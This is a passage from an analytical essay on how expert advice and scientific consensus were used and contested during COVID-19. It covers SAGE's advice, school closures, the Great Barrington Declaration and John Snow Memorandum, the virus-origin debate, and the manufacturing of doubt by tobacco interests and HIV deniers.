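| 5 March | SAGE minutes | "The science supports" isolating cases and their households, and later shielding vulnerable people |
| 9 March | SAGE draft paper | Using only some of the available measures "would be ideal" |
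| 16 March | Ferguson's team at Imperial | Suppressing the epidemic is "the only viable strategy at the current time" |
| 16 March | SAGE's modelling subgroup | The government should add general social distancing and school closures as soon as practical |
| 18 March | SAGE minutes | The evidence "now supports" closing schools nationally |

Schools closed on 20 March. The decision to close them was what Birch calls a mixed judgement, because it depended on both epidemiology and values. Ferguson's team projected that schools might have to close for about two-thirds of the time over at least 18 months. The team called this the only viable strategy, which required judging that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than the closures.

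Political assumptions had also shaped the advice earlier. John Edmunds, another modeller on SAGE, told the inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The advice that politicians said they were following therefore depended partly on scientists' guesses about what politicians would tolerate.

Birch objects to heavy advice in normal times because it creates an accountability gap. Voters can't remove the scientists who made the value judgement, and ministers can say they merely trusted their advisers. He makes an exception for emergencies if an adviser has good reason to think one action is the best way to avert a catastrophe and a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to take it. The catastrophe must also be serious enough to outweigh the adviser's ordinary duty to leave such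 choices to elected politicians. Birch thinks the mid-March advice met these conditions.

The difficulty is that the advisers decide when the exception applies. On 5 March SAGE also believed it was averting a disaster. It favoured slowing the epidemic over suppressing it because it feared that a suppressed epidemic would return in the autumn and overwhelm hospitals. Birch replies that this belief was unjustified, because SAGE assumed that no vaccine or effective contact tracing would arrive in time and that people would not change their habits for long. According to the BBC, Vallance has since accepted that scientists were "wrong" to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave. But SAGE's members presumably thought their belief was justified at the time, and a future committee may be equally confident in a mistaken belief.

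Birch's other proposal is a better safeguard. Advisers who recommend an action should also describe the circumstances in which the government would seriously regret it. On 5 March, for example, SAGE could have warned that slowing the epidemic would lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine arrived within a year. Ministers would then have known to question the assumption that no vaccine would arrive that soon.

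Light advice can also be dangerous, because ministers may do too little. On 21 September 2020 SAGE gave the government a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of bars and restaurants. The government adopted one of them, advice to work from home, and combined it with milder measures of its own. Infections continued to rise, and a second national lockdown followed. Birch thinks SAGE could justifiably have recommended the whole list, because ministers would have found a recommendation harder to ignore.

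### Fast science and the cost of delay

The philosophers Neil Levy, Eric Schliesser and Eric Winsberg have criticised governments' reliance on "fast science", research that policymakers use before other scientists have had time to test it. Climate scientists spent decades challenging one another's models, whereas the modellers of March 2020 had weeks. People used to trusting the consensus on climate change could easily trust a week-old projection just as much. Winsberg and colleagues argued that the assumptions in the Imperial model were too tentative to justify the recommendation based on it. Birch answers that several other models, and reports from Wuhan and northern Italy, also suggested that patients would overwhelm hospitals. That evidence supported urgent action, but it supported any particular measure, such as closing schools, much more weakly.

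In *Follow the science?* (2021), Simon Lohse and Stefano Canali argue that European governments drew their evidence too narrowly from biomedicine and neglected the social sciences. Social scientists could have studied, for instance, whether people would comply with the rules and how the rules would affect them. SAGE had a group of behavioural scientists, but Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modellers, told the inquiry that links between the two groups were "non-existent initially". This mattered for the forecasts because epidemic models usually assumed that people would change their behaviour only when the government intervened.

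Waiting for better evidence also did harm. Birch cites estimates that total infections in England rose from between 20,000 and 28,000 by 2 March to about two million by 23 March, when the lockdown began. This implies that the total doubled roughly every three and a third days, so it more than quadrupled with each week of delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the official response as "too little, too late". It cites modelling that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure depends on the model and covers only the first wave, but the speed of growth makes a large effect plausible.

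The inquiry rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. It also finds that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and that ministers did not examine closely enough how closing schools would affect children. These findings are compatible, because a government can act too late and also fail to consider whom its actions will harm.

The government broadly accepted the inquiry's recommendations in March 2026, but had a reservation about openness. Hallett had asked for routine publication of scientific, economic and social advice in an emergency unless there were good reasons against it. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) says that SAGE papers will appear "as and when appropriate" and that sharing advice could sometimes do harm, which leaves ministers free to cite advice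 the public has not seen.

### Six feet and the American classroom

The American advice to stay six feet apart shows how a rough judgement can come to look like a scientific finding. Fauci told congressional investigators in January 2024 that the rule "sort of just appeared". He later explained that it came from the CDC and that he had meant only that no clinical trial supported it. CDC guidance for hospitals had already discussed the distance in 2007. It treated three feet as the traditional danger zone around a patient, but noted that droplets had apparently travelled six feet or more in outbreaks of smallpox and SARS. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, has said that the CDC first proposed ten feet and that six was a compromise after a White House official called ten unworkable. Gottlieb was not in government at the time, so his account is second-hand.

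A compromise of this kind can be sensible, because risk falls gradually with distance, with no cutoff at six feet, and a rule that people can't follow protects nobody. The WHO recommended at least one metre, or about three feet. But any such number includes a judgement about how much risk to accept in order to limit disruption, and officials seldom said so.

The six-foot rule forced many schools to teach pupils in shifts or keep them at home. If each desk needs a square six feet wide, a classroom of 720 square feet holds 20 pupils. At three feet it would hold 80, far more than any normal class. In March 2021 researchers reported that infection rates among pupils were similar in Massachusetts districts that required three feet and those that required six, with nearly everyone wearing masks. Their confidence interval included a difference of a third or more in either direction. The CDC reduced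 its recommended distance for most classrooms to three feet that month.

Later evidence shows that open schools increased the spread of the virus, though less than many people had feared. Eleven school districts in North Carolina, with more than 90,000 pupils and staff who wore masks, traced only 32 infections to school over nine weeks in the autumn of 2020, compared with 773 acquired elsewhere. Contact tracing may have missed some cases without symptoms. Sweden provided a better test in the spring of 2020, when it moved teaching online for older teenagers but not for younger ones. Parents whose children still went to school had about 17 per cent higher odds of infection than parents whose children stayed at home. The odds for teachers in open schools were about twice those for teachers who taught online.

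The harm to education was substantial. Maciej Jakubowski, Tomasz Gajderowicz and Harry Patrinos (2025) estimated from international tests that pupils' maths scores had fallen by the equivalent of about seven months of learning, with larger losses where schools had closed for longer. In the United States, a team including the Harvard economist Thomas Kane found that pupils who spent most of the 2020–21 school year learning remotely lost about half a year of progress in maths, compared with about a fifth of a year for those who attended in person for nearly all of it. Other differences between the districts may explain part of that gap.

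These findings make a long closure look much harder to defend than a short one, but a school board still had to decide how to weigh a teacher's doubled risk against a pupil's lost half-year. The answer could reasonably differ for a district with many elderly teachers or one that could improve its ventilation.

### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that American experts and officials adopted drastic restrictions without an honest debate about their costs. Before the pandemic, planners had rated the evidence for most such measures as very weak and warned that the measures would be expensive. Lee told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that COVID-19 mortality before vaccines arrived was no lower in states that issued stay-at-home orders sooner or kept schools closed longer. She told PBS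 that Democratic states had stayed locked down two and a half times as long as Republican ones.

Replying to their critics in the magazine *Boston Review*, Macedo and Lee say that nobody has shown that the measures reduced overall deaths, but they do not claim that the measures achieved nothing. They cite Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, who tested nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no clear pattern in the effects of government policy.

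The physician Adam Gaffney, who treated COVID-19 patients in intensive care near Boston, answers in Boston Review that comparisons between states can't reveal much because the states differed in so many other ways. He emphasises the value of delaying infection. One study of antibodies in donated blood suggested that four out of five Americans had not caught the virus by May 2021, and vaccines then made infection much less deadly. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that changes in behaviour and vaccination together saved close to 800,000 American lives. According to a Brookings summary, neither would have been enough alone, since without the changes in behaviour most people would have caught the virus before they could be vaccinated.

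The two sides partly measure different things. Atkeson and Kissler's estimate includes everything people did to avoid infection, much of it voluntary, whereas Macedo and Lee compare government orders. If people in Florida avoided crowds without an order, staying apart could have saved many lives in every state while long compulsory closures added little. The evidence for social distancing is therefore stronger than the evidence for prolonged orders. But failing to find an effect on deaths across states does not rule out a useful one, because differences between the states could have hidden it. The mask trials likewise could not rule out a benefit.

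O'Connor and Weatherall, two philosophers of science, object that a decision that turns out badly was not necessarily a bad decision. In March 2020 officials knew that hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed and that China's lockdown appeared to have worked. O'Connor and Weatherall concede that school closures did severe harm. *Boston Review*'s contributors also disagree about whose interests the policies served. Macedo and Lee say that professionals who could work from home overlooked the burdens on everyone else. Gaffney answers that the virus killed working-class people and people of colour at higher rates, and that these groups supported school closures more than others did.

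The defence that officials had limited information weakens with time. Macedo and Lee point out that by 17 May 2020 children in 22 European countries had been back at school for three or four weeks, and that education ministers there had heard of no significant rise in infections. This was early evidence from places where the virus was often receding, but it gave American officials a reason to reconsider keeping schools closed. They also cite research by Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger, who found that support for Donald Trump and weak teachers' unions were far better predictors of which school districts reopened than the local severity of the epidemic was.

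The public health law scholar Wendy Parmet, in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), accepts that experts made serious mistakes but notes that many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, against the advice of many public health experts. She sees the hospitality industry's influence in this. Those states made a judgement about which activities mattered most, and that judgement did not come from the science.

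### When officials may rely on the experts

Democratic governments can't ask every citizen to check the science behind every law, so they need a principle for deciding what to take for granted. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that when citizens and officials decide basic questions of justice, they should give one another reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could accept. Such public reasons may include "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". An official who requires clean drinking water may therefore rely on germ theory, even if some citizens reject it.

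Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that policies which depend on technical research can be democratically legitimate even when most citizens can't judge the science, if laypeople can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree. They can look at the experts' qualifications, honesty and responses to criticism. Her argument justifies deferring to experts only on the question they have answered, but it is a strong one, because the alternative is to let the least informed objector veto any policy that relies on specialised knowledge.

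Rawls's condition also raises the problem of who decides whether a finding is controversial. If public disagreement were enough, a well-funded campaign could disqualify a finding, so the relevant disagreement has to be among competent researchers. But early in a pandemic, these researchers may disagree about nearly everything that matters. A government that refused to use any disputed estimate would still be choosing a policy, since leaving schools open also relies on a guess about what will happen.

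The most defensible view is that officials may act on unsettled science if they do not overstate what it has established. They should tell the public what scientists agree on, which uncertain assumptions the government is relying on and whose losses it has decided to accept. Because the evidence will change, they should also say when they will review the decision. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, came close to doing this on 23 April 2020, when she told the public that "the science will never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgements. She could still have been wrong about the restrictions, but people who opposed them would have known that they were disagreeing with her judgement rather than with the scientists.

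## What do open letters signed by scientists show about expert opinion?

During the pandemic many scientists joined these arguments by signing open letters. The signatures are poor evidence that many scientists agree, although organisers usually publish them to show this. Some letters contain good arguments, which deserve an answer whoever signs them. For example, the physics was the best reason to accept the appeal to recognise airborne transmission, which 239 scientists supported.

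The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how many scientists agree with it, because signers select themselves and nobody knows how many others read it and declined. A survey researcher, by contrast, decides whom to ask and can report how many replied. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 scientists in a field oppose a policy and 10,000 support it. If one supporter in five signs a letter and one opponent in a hundred signs a rival letter, the supporters will have 2,000 names and the opponents 900, so the minority will seem to outnumber the majority by more than two to one.

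An open letter usually makes several claims, so a signature does not show which of them the signer cares about or even believes. *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (Ioannidis, 2020) describes a survey of people who had signed a petition against the term "statistical significance". Several had not read the petition before signing, and many disagreed with some of its points. Ioannidis, who later criticized the COVID-19 Delphi panel, adds that junior researchers may not feel free to refuse a senior colleague's invitation to sign, and that signers hardly ever disclose conflicts of interest.

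Open letters are better evidence against a claim of unanimity than of how widely a view is held. If an official says that no serious scientist holds a view, a dozen specialists who sign a letter supporting it prove the official wrong, but they could be less than 1 per cent of their field.

### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

Two days after Ioannidis's article appeared, professors Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the Great Barrington Declaration (2020) at a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious damage, above all to the young and the working class, and that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely as the young to die of COVID-19.

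The Great Barrington Declaration proposed an alternative to lockdowns called "Focused Protection". People at low risk would return to normal life immediately, and many would become immune by catching the virus. Nursing homes would rely on staff who had already recovered and frequently test everyone else who came in. Retired people living at home would have their groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. This arrangement was meant to last until the population reached herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for new infections to stop rising.

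The reply, *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020), was a letter with 31 authors published in the *Lancet* in mid-October and is better known as the John Snow Memorandum. Alwan and colleagues called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" and wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

The two groups agreed on more than their supporters suggested. Both wanted to protect vulnerable people, and both accepted that lockdowns did harm. Their main disagreements were of different kinds:

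| Question | Declaration | Memorandum | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a country protect the vulnerable while the virus spreads among everyone else? | Yes, with measures that public health professionals know how to organise | No. Up to 30 per cent of people are vulnerable in some regions, and outbreaks do not stay in one group | Factual |
| Does infection give lasting immunity? | Enough for every population to reach herd immunity eventually | Nobody knows, and people can catch the virus again | Factual |
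| Is it worth waiting for a vaccine? | No, the wait would do irreparable damage | Yes, vaccines should arrive within months | Partly a forecast, partly values |
| Who should bear the burden? | Not the young and the poor, who gain least from restrictions | Not the vulnerable, whose long isolation would be "highly unethical" | Values |

The Memorandum's forecast was right. Britain began vaccinating people on 8 December 2020, which meant that many who avoided infection that autumn could be vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. The Memorandum was also right to doubt that immunity would last, since new variants reinfected large numbers of people, although earlier infection still gave some protection against severe illness. No country tried Focused Protection as proposed, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but it faced obvious practical problems. For example, its proponents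 suggested that older people who lived with their families could move temporarily into empty hotel rooms, but LaRock (2021), in *The Politics of Scientific Consensus*, points out that few rooms would be empty once the hotels had reopened.

Evidence alone could not have settled who should bear the burden or whether a minister should close schools. Some signers gave both moral and factual reasons. In *COVID-19*, a post on his website, the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme called the Declaration's approach "more compassionate, just and sustainable" and also predicted that a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm. The vaccine's arrival may have changed his mind about the strategy without changing his values, but his name would still have been on the list.

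The Memorandum's title claimed a scientific consensus. Its first paragraph more modestly offered "our view of the current evidence-based consensus". Much of what followed was well supported, such as the statement that COVID-19 was several times as deadly as seasonal influenza. But the letter also included a strategy and a moral judgement about isolating people, which a consensus among virologists and epidemiologists could not have covered. Nobody had measured how many experts agreed with the whole letter. Dominic Pimenta, a doctor who signed it, nevertheless wrote on the day of publication that the science was not divided.

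Far more people signed the Declaration than the Memorandum. By November 2021 the Declaration's website listed 811,461 "concerned citizens", 44,541 medical practitioners and 15,019 medical and public health scientists, while the Memorandum had about 4,200 names. Signers of the Declaration chose their own category on an online form, and Sky News found invented names, including a "Dr Johnny Bananas". Even if all the listed practitioners were genuine, they would be only about one in every 300 doctors in the world. The rest may have disagreed with the Declaration, had no opinion or never heard of it. The Memorandum's shorter list also doesn't show what non-signers thought.

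### The call for a "take down"

On 8 October 2020 Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, emailed Anthony Fauci about the Declaration. He called its authors "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". Fauci replied the same night with a critical article from *Wired*. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), the think tank that had hosted the authors, obtained Collins's email through a freedom of information request. RealClearInvestigations' *The COVID-Era Smearing and Resurrection of Trump NIH Appointee Dr. Jay Bhattacharya* (2025) reprints it.

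In December 2021, Collins refused to apologise and said that following the Declaration would have cost hundreds of thousands of lives, according to Fox News' *Outgoing NIH director says hundreds of thousands would have died from COVID*. He later regretted some of his wording. In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Francis Collins Says the Great Barrington Declaration Tried to ‘Short Circuit’ the Science*, he said that the Declaration's authors had been trying to change national policy before anyone could debate their plan, that 14 public health associations had condemned it within days, and that he did not regret calling it dangerous.

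Collins's worry about speed was reasonable, since the authors met the US health secretary the day after they signed. He also did nothing improper in wanting a published rebuttal, which the authors could answer. The word "fringe" is harder to defend, because it implied that very few experts shared the authors' view, and Collins had no count to support that. The associations' statement is some evidence that the Declaration was a minority position in public health, but associations' leaders write such statements, usually without polling their members.

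Collins directed the NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Scientists who learn that its director despises a view may keep quiet about it, which makes the view look rarer than it is. The email can't have had this effect in 2020, because it was still private. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, quoted in Science-Based Medicine, objected that Collins's view on lockdowns and school closures was "just one opinion of many". Collins told congressional investigators in January 2024 that science can succeed only with open debate, according to a transcript that the House Oversight Committee (2024) released. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

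### Comparing the signers' citations

Ioannidis tried to test whether the Declaration really was a minority view among experts. In *Citation impact and social media visibility*, published in the journal *BMJ Open* in February 2022, he compared 47 of its leading signers with 34 of the Memorandum's. He checked whether they were among the most cited scientists, which mostly meant the top 2 per cent of their fields, and counted their followers on Twitter:

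| | Declaration (47 signers) | Memorandum (34 signers) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most cited scientists | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| More than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Ioannidis concluded that the Declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report compared with" the Memorandum. He suggested that the Memorandum's larger Twitter following had helped create the impression that most knowledgeable scientists supported it, and wrote that the citation data contradicted that impression.

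Open letters signed by scientists do not show what experts in general think. In *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), published on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that Ioannidis measured the standing of the signers, when the question was what experts in general thought. By Ioannidis's figures, about eight million scientists had published enough to be ranked, so the top 2 per cent would be about 160,000 people. Ioannidis found 36 of them among the leading signers of the two letters combined, and he acknowledges that the vast majority of the most influential scientists signed neither. His study contains no information about the opinions of those who didn't sign, which would decide whether the Declaration was a minority view.

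The comparison shows that accomplished scientists signed both letters, which is a fair answer to anyone who dismissed the Declaration's supporters as cranks. But highly cited scientists may lack relevant expertise, and the Declaration's most cited signers included specialists in meteorology, ecology and philosophy. Ioannidis regards this breadth as a possible strength, because lockdowns affected much more than infections. That is a good argument about the policy, but a meteorologist's citations do not make the forecast about herd immunity more credible.

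Critics paid most attention to his use of the "Kardashian index", which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number that their citations would predict:

K = followers / (43.3 × C^0.32)

Here C is the scientist's total number of citations. Someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers, so 50,000 followers would give an index of about 61. The geneticist Neil Hall proposed the index in 2014 after looking at 40 scientists, and called anyone scoring above 5 a "Science Kardashian". Orac (2022) reports in *Science Kardashians versus the Great Barrington Declaration* that Hall meant it as satire. Orac is the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski, who, with one of the Memorandum's authors, had written an article attacking the Declaration. His criticisms of the index are still sound. It penalises young scientists, who have had little time to collect citations, and it does not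 favour either side, since Karol Sikora, who signed the Declaration, scored 2,569.

Ioannidis warns in the article that neither signatures nor citations can show that a document is correct. AIER nevertheless used his results to argue that the Memorandum's signers had won the public argument through social media.

### The *Lancet* letter on the virus's origin

Other letters addressed the factual question of where the virus came from. The main hypotheses are that somebody caught it from an animal in the ordinary way, or that somebody was infected during research. A research accident need not involve an engineered virus, because scientists could have accidentally infected themselves with a natural virus they had collected from bats. Several of the early statements did not clearly distinguish between a research accident and an engineered virus.

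On 19 February 2020 the *Lancet* published a statement in which 27 scientists expressed solidarity with their Chinese colleagues and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests. Campaigners later obtained emails showing that the zoologist Peter Daszak had drafted the statement and had not wanted readers to identify it with any one organisation. Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that had passed American government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. Several other signers also held positions with the group. In June 2021 the *Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak.

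A laboratory accident in Wuhan would have been disastrous for EcoHealth Alliance, so its leader had a strong reason to condemn the idea whether or not it was true. This does not show he was wrong or insincere, and many of the other signers had no such interest. But readers in 2020 thought the statement was the spontaneous view of 27 independent experts. They could have given it less weight if they had known who organised it.

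### "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2"

The next month Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Ian Lipkin, Edward Holmes and Robert Garry published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They argued from the virus's genome that nobody had deliberately engineered it. For example, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells worked well, but not in the way computer models would have led a designer to choose. A pangolin coronavirus had a very similar part, so evolution could produce it. They wrote that it was then impossible to prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin, but that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

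In private messages, which a congressional subcommittee released in 2023, they were less confident. On 31 January 2020 Andersen had told Fauci that some features of the virus might look engineered. In early February he wrote to his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing that kind of work. Rambaut worried about the political consequences of accusing China even of an accident. He suggested that since they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape, they should attribute the virus to natural processes. In April, a month after publication, Andersen still hadn't fully ruled out that someone had grown the virus in a laboratory.

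The authors say that they changed their minds as evidence came in, particularly the pangolin sequences. Scientists should do that, and an early suspicion in a private message is not a considered conclusion. This is a good defence of their argument against engineering, but it does not cover the April message or explain how they moved from being unable to disprove an accident to finding it implausible. The genome would look much the same whether an unmodified natural virus had infected a market trader or a researcher, so it gives almost no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

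Many people took the paper as settling the whole question. *Assessment of the Dissemination of COVID-19–Related Articles Across Social Media* found that the COVID-19 article with the most online attention was a letter, almost certainly this one, arguing from the genome that nobody had built the virus in a laboratory. By June the rheumatologist Fraser Birrell (2020), in *Inaugural Lifestyle Medicine Editorial*, wrote of "a current scientific consensus" that the virus was of natural origin, citing its 96 per cent match with a known bat virus. The remaining 4 per cent is about 1,200 differences, far too many for the bat virus to be the immediate source. The match therefore could not show how the immediate source, an unknown closer relative, reached people. In his next sentence, Birrell noted that the first SARS virus had caused several outbreaks from laboratories.

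### Was the early claim of consensus warranted?

In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover both "remain viable" as explanations for the origin of COVID-19. They complained that a joint study by the WHO and China, which had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", had not given the two hypotheses balanced consideration. The signers included Jesse Bloom, who studies how viruses evolve, and Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher. The letter showed that serious specialists wanted to investigate the possibility of an accident, but 18 signatures could not show that most virologists agreed with them.

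In *Manufacturing Consensus*, Mills (2021) argues that there never was a scientific consensus on the origin. Mills sees value in consensus, and thinks science depends on institutions that refuse to reopen settled questions, such as whether the earth goes round the sun. But Mills objects that some experts used the authority of consensus to close a question that was still open.

Mills is right that the claim was unwarranted, though the evidence doesn't show that most specialists disagreed with it. In early 2020 nobody had surveyed them, the evidence was a few weeks old, and some of those who seemed most certain privately had doubts. Experts could have said that the virus showed no clear sign of engineering, that most previous epidemics of this kind had begun with animals, and that nobody had yet ruled out an accident. By January 2024 Collins agreed that the laboratory hypothesis was not a conspiracy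 theory, according to *Wenstrup Issues Key Takeaways from Interview with Dr. Francis Collins* (2024), a press release from the Republican majority of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic.

A survey later measured how expert opinion was divided, which the letters had not done. In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the answers of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists, 14.8 per cent of those it had contacted, on the origin of covid-19. On average they gave a natural origin a probability of 77 per cent, a research accident 21 per cent and anything else 2 per cent. About one in five gave a non-natural origin a probability of at least 50 per cent.

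The average hides how much the respondents disagreed. If the one-fifth gave a natural origin a 25 per cent chance on average, the others must have averaged about 90 per cent. Most respondents therefore favoured a natural origin, many of them strongly, but they were well short of the near-unanimity that "consensus" implies. With so few replies, the balance of opinion in the field could be rather different. The survey also does not show what specialists thought in February 2020, because by the time they answered they had seen four more years of evidence and argument.

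### Which origin does the evidence favour?

The faults of the *Lancet* letter are not evidence that the virus came from a laboratory. Daszak would have wanted to protect his organisation's reputation whether or not it did, and Andersen's messages show only what he suspected.

The strongest evidence for a natural origin concerns the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Michael Worobey, who had signed the *Science* letter, led a 2022 study that mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, including those of people with no known connection to it. Swabs from the market contained the virus, and some from the same stalls contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it.

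None of this evidence is conclusive. Doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. Bloom found that swabs with more of the virus did not tend to contain more raccoon dog material. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which the authorities closed and disinfected on 1 January 2020.

The case for an accident is more circumstantial. The outbreak began in a city with one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses, hundreds of miles from where the closest known relatives of the virus live. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance and partners including the Wuhan institute asked an American defence agency for money to insert into such viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has. The agency rejected the application. The proposal makes an accident easier to imagine, but there is no public evidence that any laboratory had the virus, or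 a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. A natural origin is more likely on the published evidence, but that evidence is much weaker than the evidence that a virus causes the disease.

Intelligence agencies disagree:

| Body | Date | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 2021, unchanged in 2023 | Natural | Low |
| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory | Moderate |
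| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related | Low |
| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020, made public by newspapers in 2025 | Laboratory | 80 to 95 per cent |

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these assessments, and counting agencies is no better than counting signatures, because the agencies share much of their information. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or hard to interpret. In April 2025 the White House nevertheless replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. The White House expressed more certainty than the CIA had three months earlier, repeating the 2020 mistake of claiming too much certainty, this time in favor of a laboratory leak.

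The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had requested. The missing information included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The group was not unanimous. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names from the report.

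## How can an outsider tell useful dissent from manufactured doubt?

Dissent is disagreement with a consensus by someone with relevant expertise. It can correct a serious mistake, as it did when aerosol scientists challenged the official view of how COVID-19 spreads. But companies and campaigners can also manufacture doubt by creating an appearance of scientific disagreement to serve an interest outside science. Outsiders find manufactured doubt hard to recognise because it often consists of real studies by qualified people.

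### The tobacco strategy

In 1953 American newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), drawing on the work of Oreskes and her fellow historian Erik Conway, recounts that the heads of six tobacco companies met that December and agreed to use science to counter such findings. The companies set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised findings favourable to smoking.

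Part of the strategy was selective sharing, in which the companies publicised independent research that suited them. They also funded their own research and published it only if it supported them. Companies can do both without falsifying data.

Suppose a product is harmful, and 100 teams each run a small, honest study with a 30 per cent chance of missing the harm. About 30 of them will find nothing, and the company can publicise those studies. If a study of a harmless product would find nothing 95 per cent of the time, each of these results cuts the odds of harm to about a third of their previous value. A reader who saw just five of them and took them for a fair sample would divide the odds by about 300.

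The full set of 100 studies suggests that the product is harmful, because a harmless one would have produced about 95 studies that found nothing, rather than 30. The reader therefore needs to know how many studies there were, as well as how many the company can cite. Larger studies would also have given the company fewer such findings to cite. If the researchers had combined the same participants into ten studies, each ten times the size, all ten would almost certainly have detected the harm.

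Weatherall and colleagues studied the strategy by extending Zollman's computer model of scientists choosing between two treatments. They added policymakers, who start out sceptical of the better treatment and hear from some of the scientists, and a propagandist, who sends the policymakers only the results that favour the worse one. Under many conditions, the scientists settled on the better treatment while the policymakers became almost certain that the other was better. If the better treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the other works half the time, about a quarter of ten-patient trials of the better treatment will show more failures than successes, compared with fewer than one in a thousand trials with 1,000 patients.

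The policymakers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists, when the trials were larger and when the treatments differed more. Adding scientists did not generally help if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because it gave the propagandist more stray results. Slow debate could also help the propagandist, because in a hard case the delay that protects Zollman's loosely connected scientists from mistakes leaves more time to mislead everyone else.

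Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In the model, policymakers were slower to accept the truth when their only source was a journalist who always reported one result for each side. American broadcasters worked under a rule of this kind from 1949 to 1987, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its research on air.

The policymakers in the model somewhat naively treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. People who knew that a propagandist had chosen the studies could discount them. The model also can't show how much the strategy delayed action on smoking, because many legislators smoked and the companies gave money to politicians.

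### HIV denial in South Africa

Dissent can do great harm even when no industry is behind it. Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, was a professor at Berkeley who had won acclaim for his research on cancer genes. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the new president of South Africa, announced that the AIDS drug AZT was dangerous and that his government would not provide it. He later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS at all. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that Duesberg and other deniers served on Mbeki's advisory panel.

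More than 5,000 scientists and doctors responded by signing *The Durban Declaration* (2000), timed for an international AIDS conference in Durban. The organisers required signers to have a medical degree or doctorate and asked employees of commercial companies not to sign. The signers summarised the evidence and warned that continued doubt "will cost lives". One printed version wrongly states that all children with AIDS are born to infected mothers, when some had caught the virus from blood products. But their case did not depend on that sentence or on the number of signatures.

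The government also restricted the use of nevirapine, which its manufacturer had offered free and which roughly halved transmission from mothers to babies. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated the deaths caused by the policy. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could have had treatment and the share who did. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died. Treatment reached 23 per cent of those who needed it, and they judged that it could have reached 50 per cent, so they attributed 86,400 of that year's deaths to the policy. They attributed about 334,000 deaths to it over the whole period and estimated that 35,000 babies were infected needlessly.

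The total depends heavily on how quickly South Africa could have expanded treatment. It is about 227,000 if coverage could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, and about 503,000 if it could have reached 70 per cent. Botswana reached 85 per cent, although it is a much smaller country.

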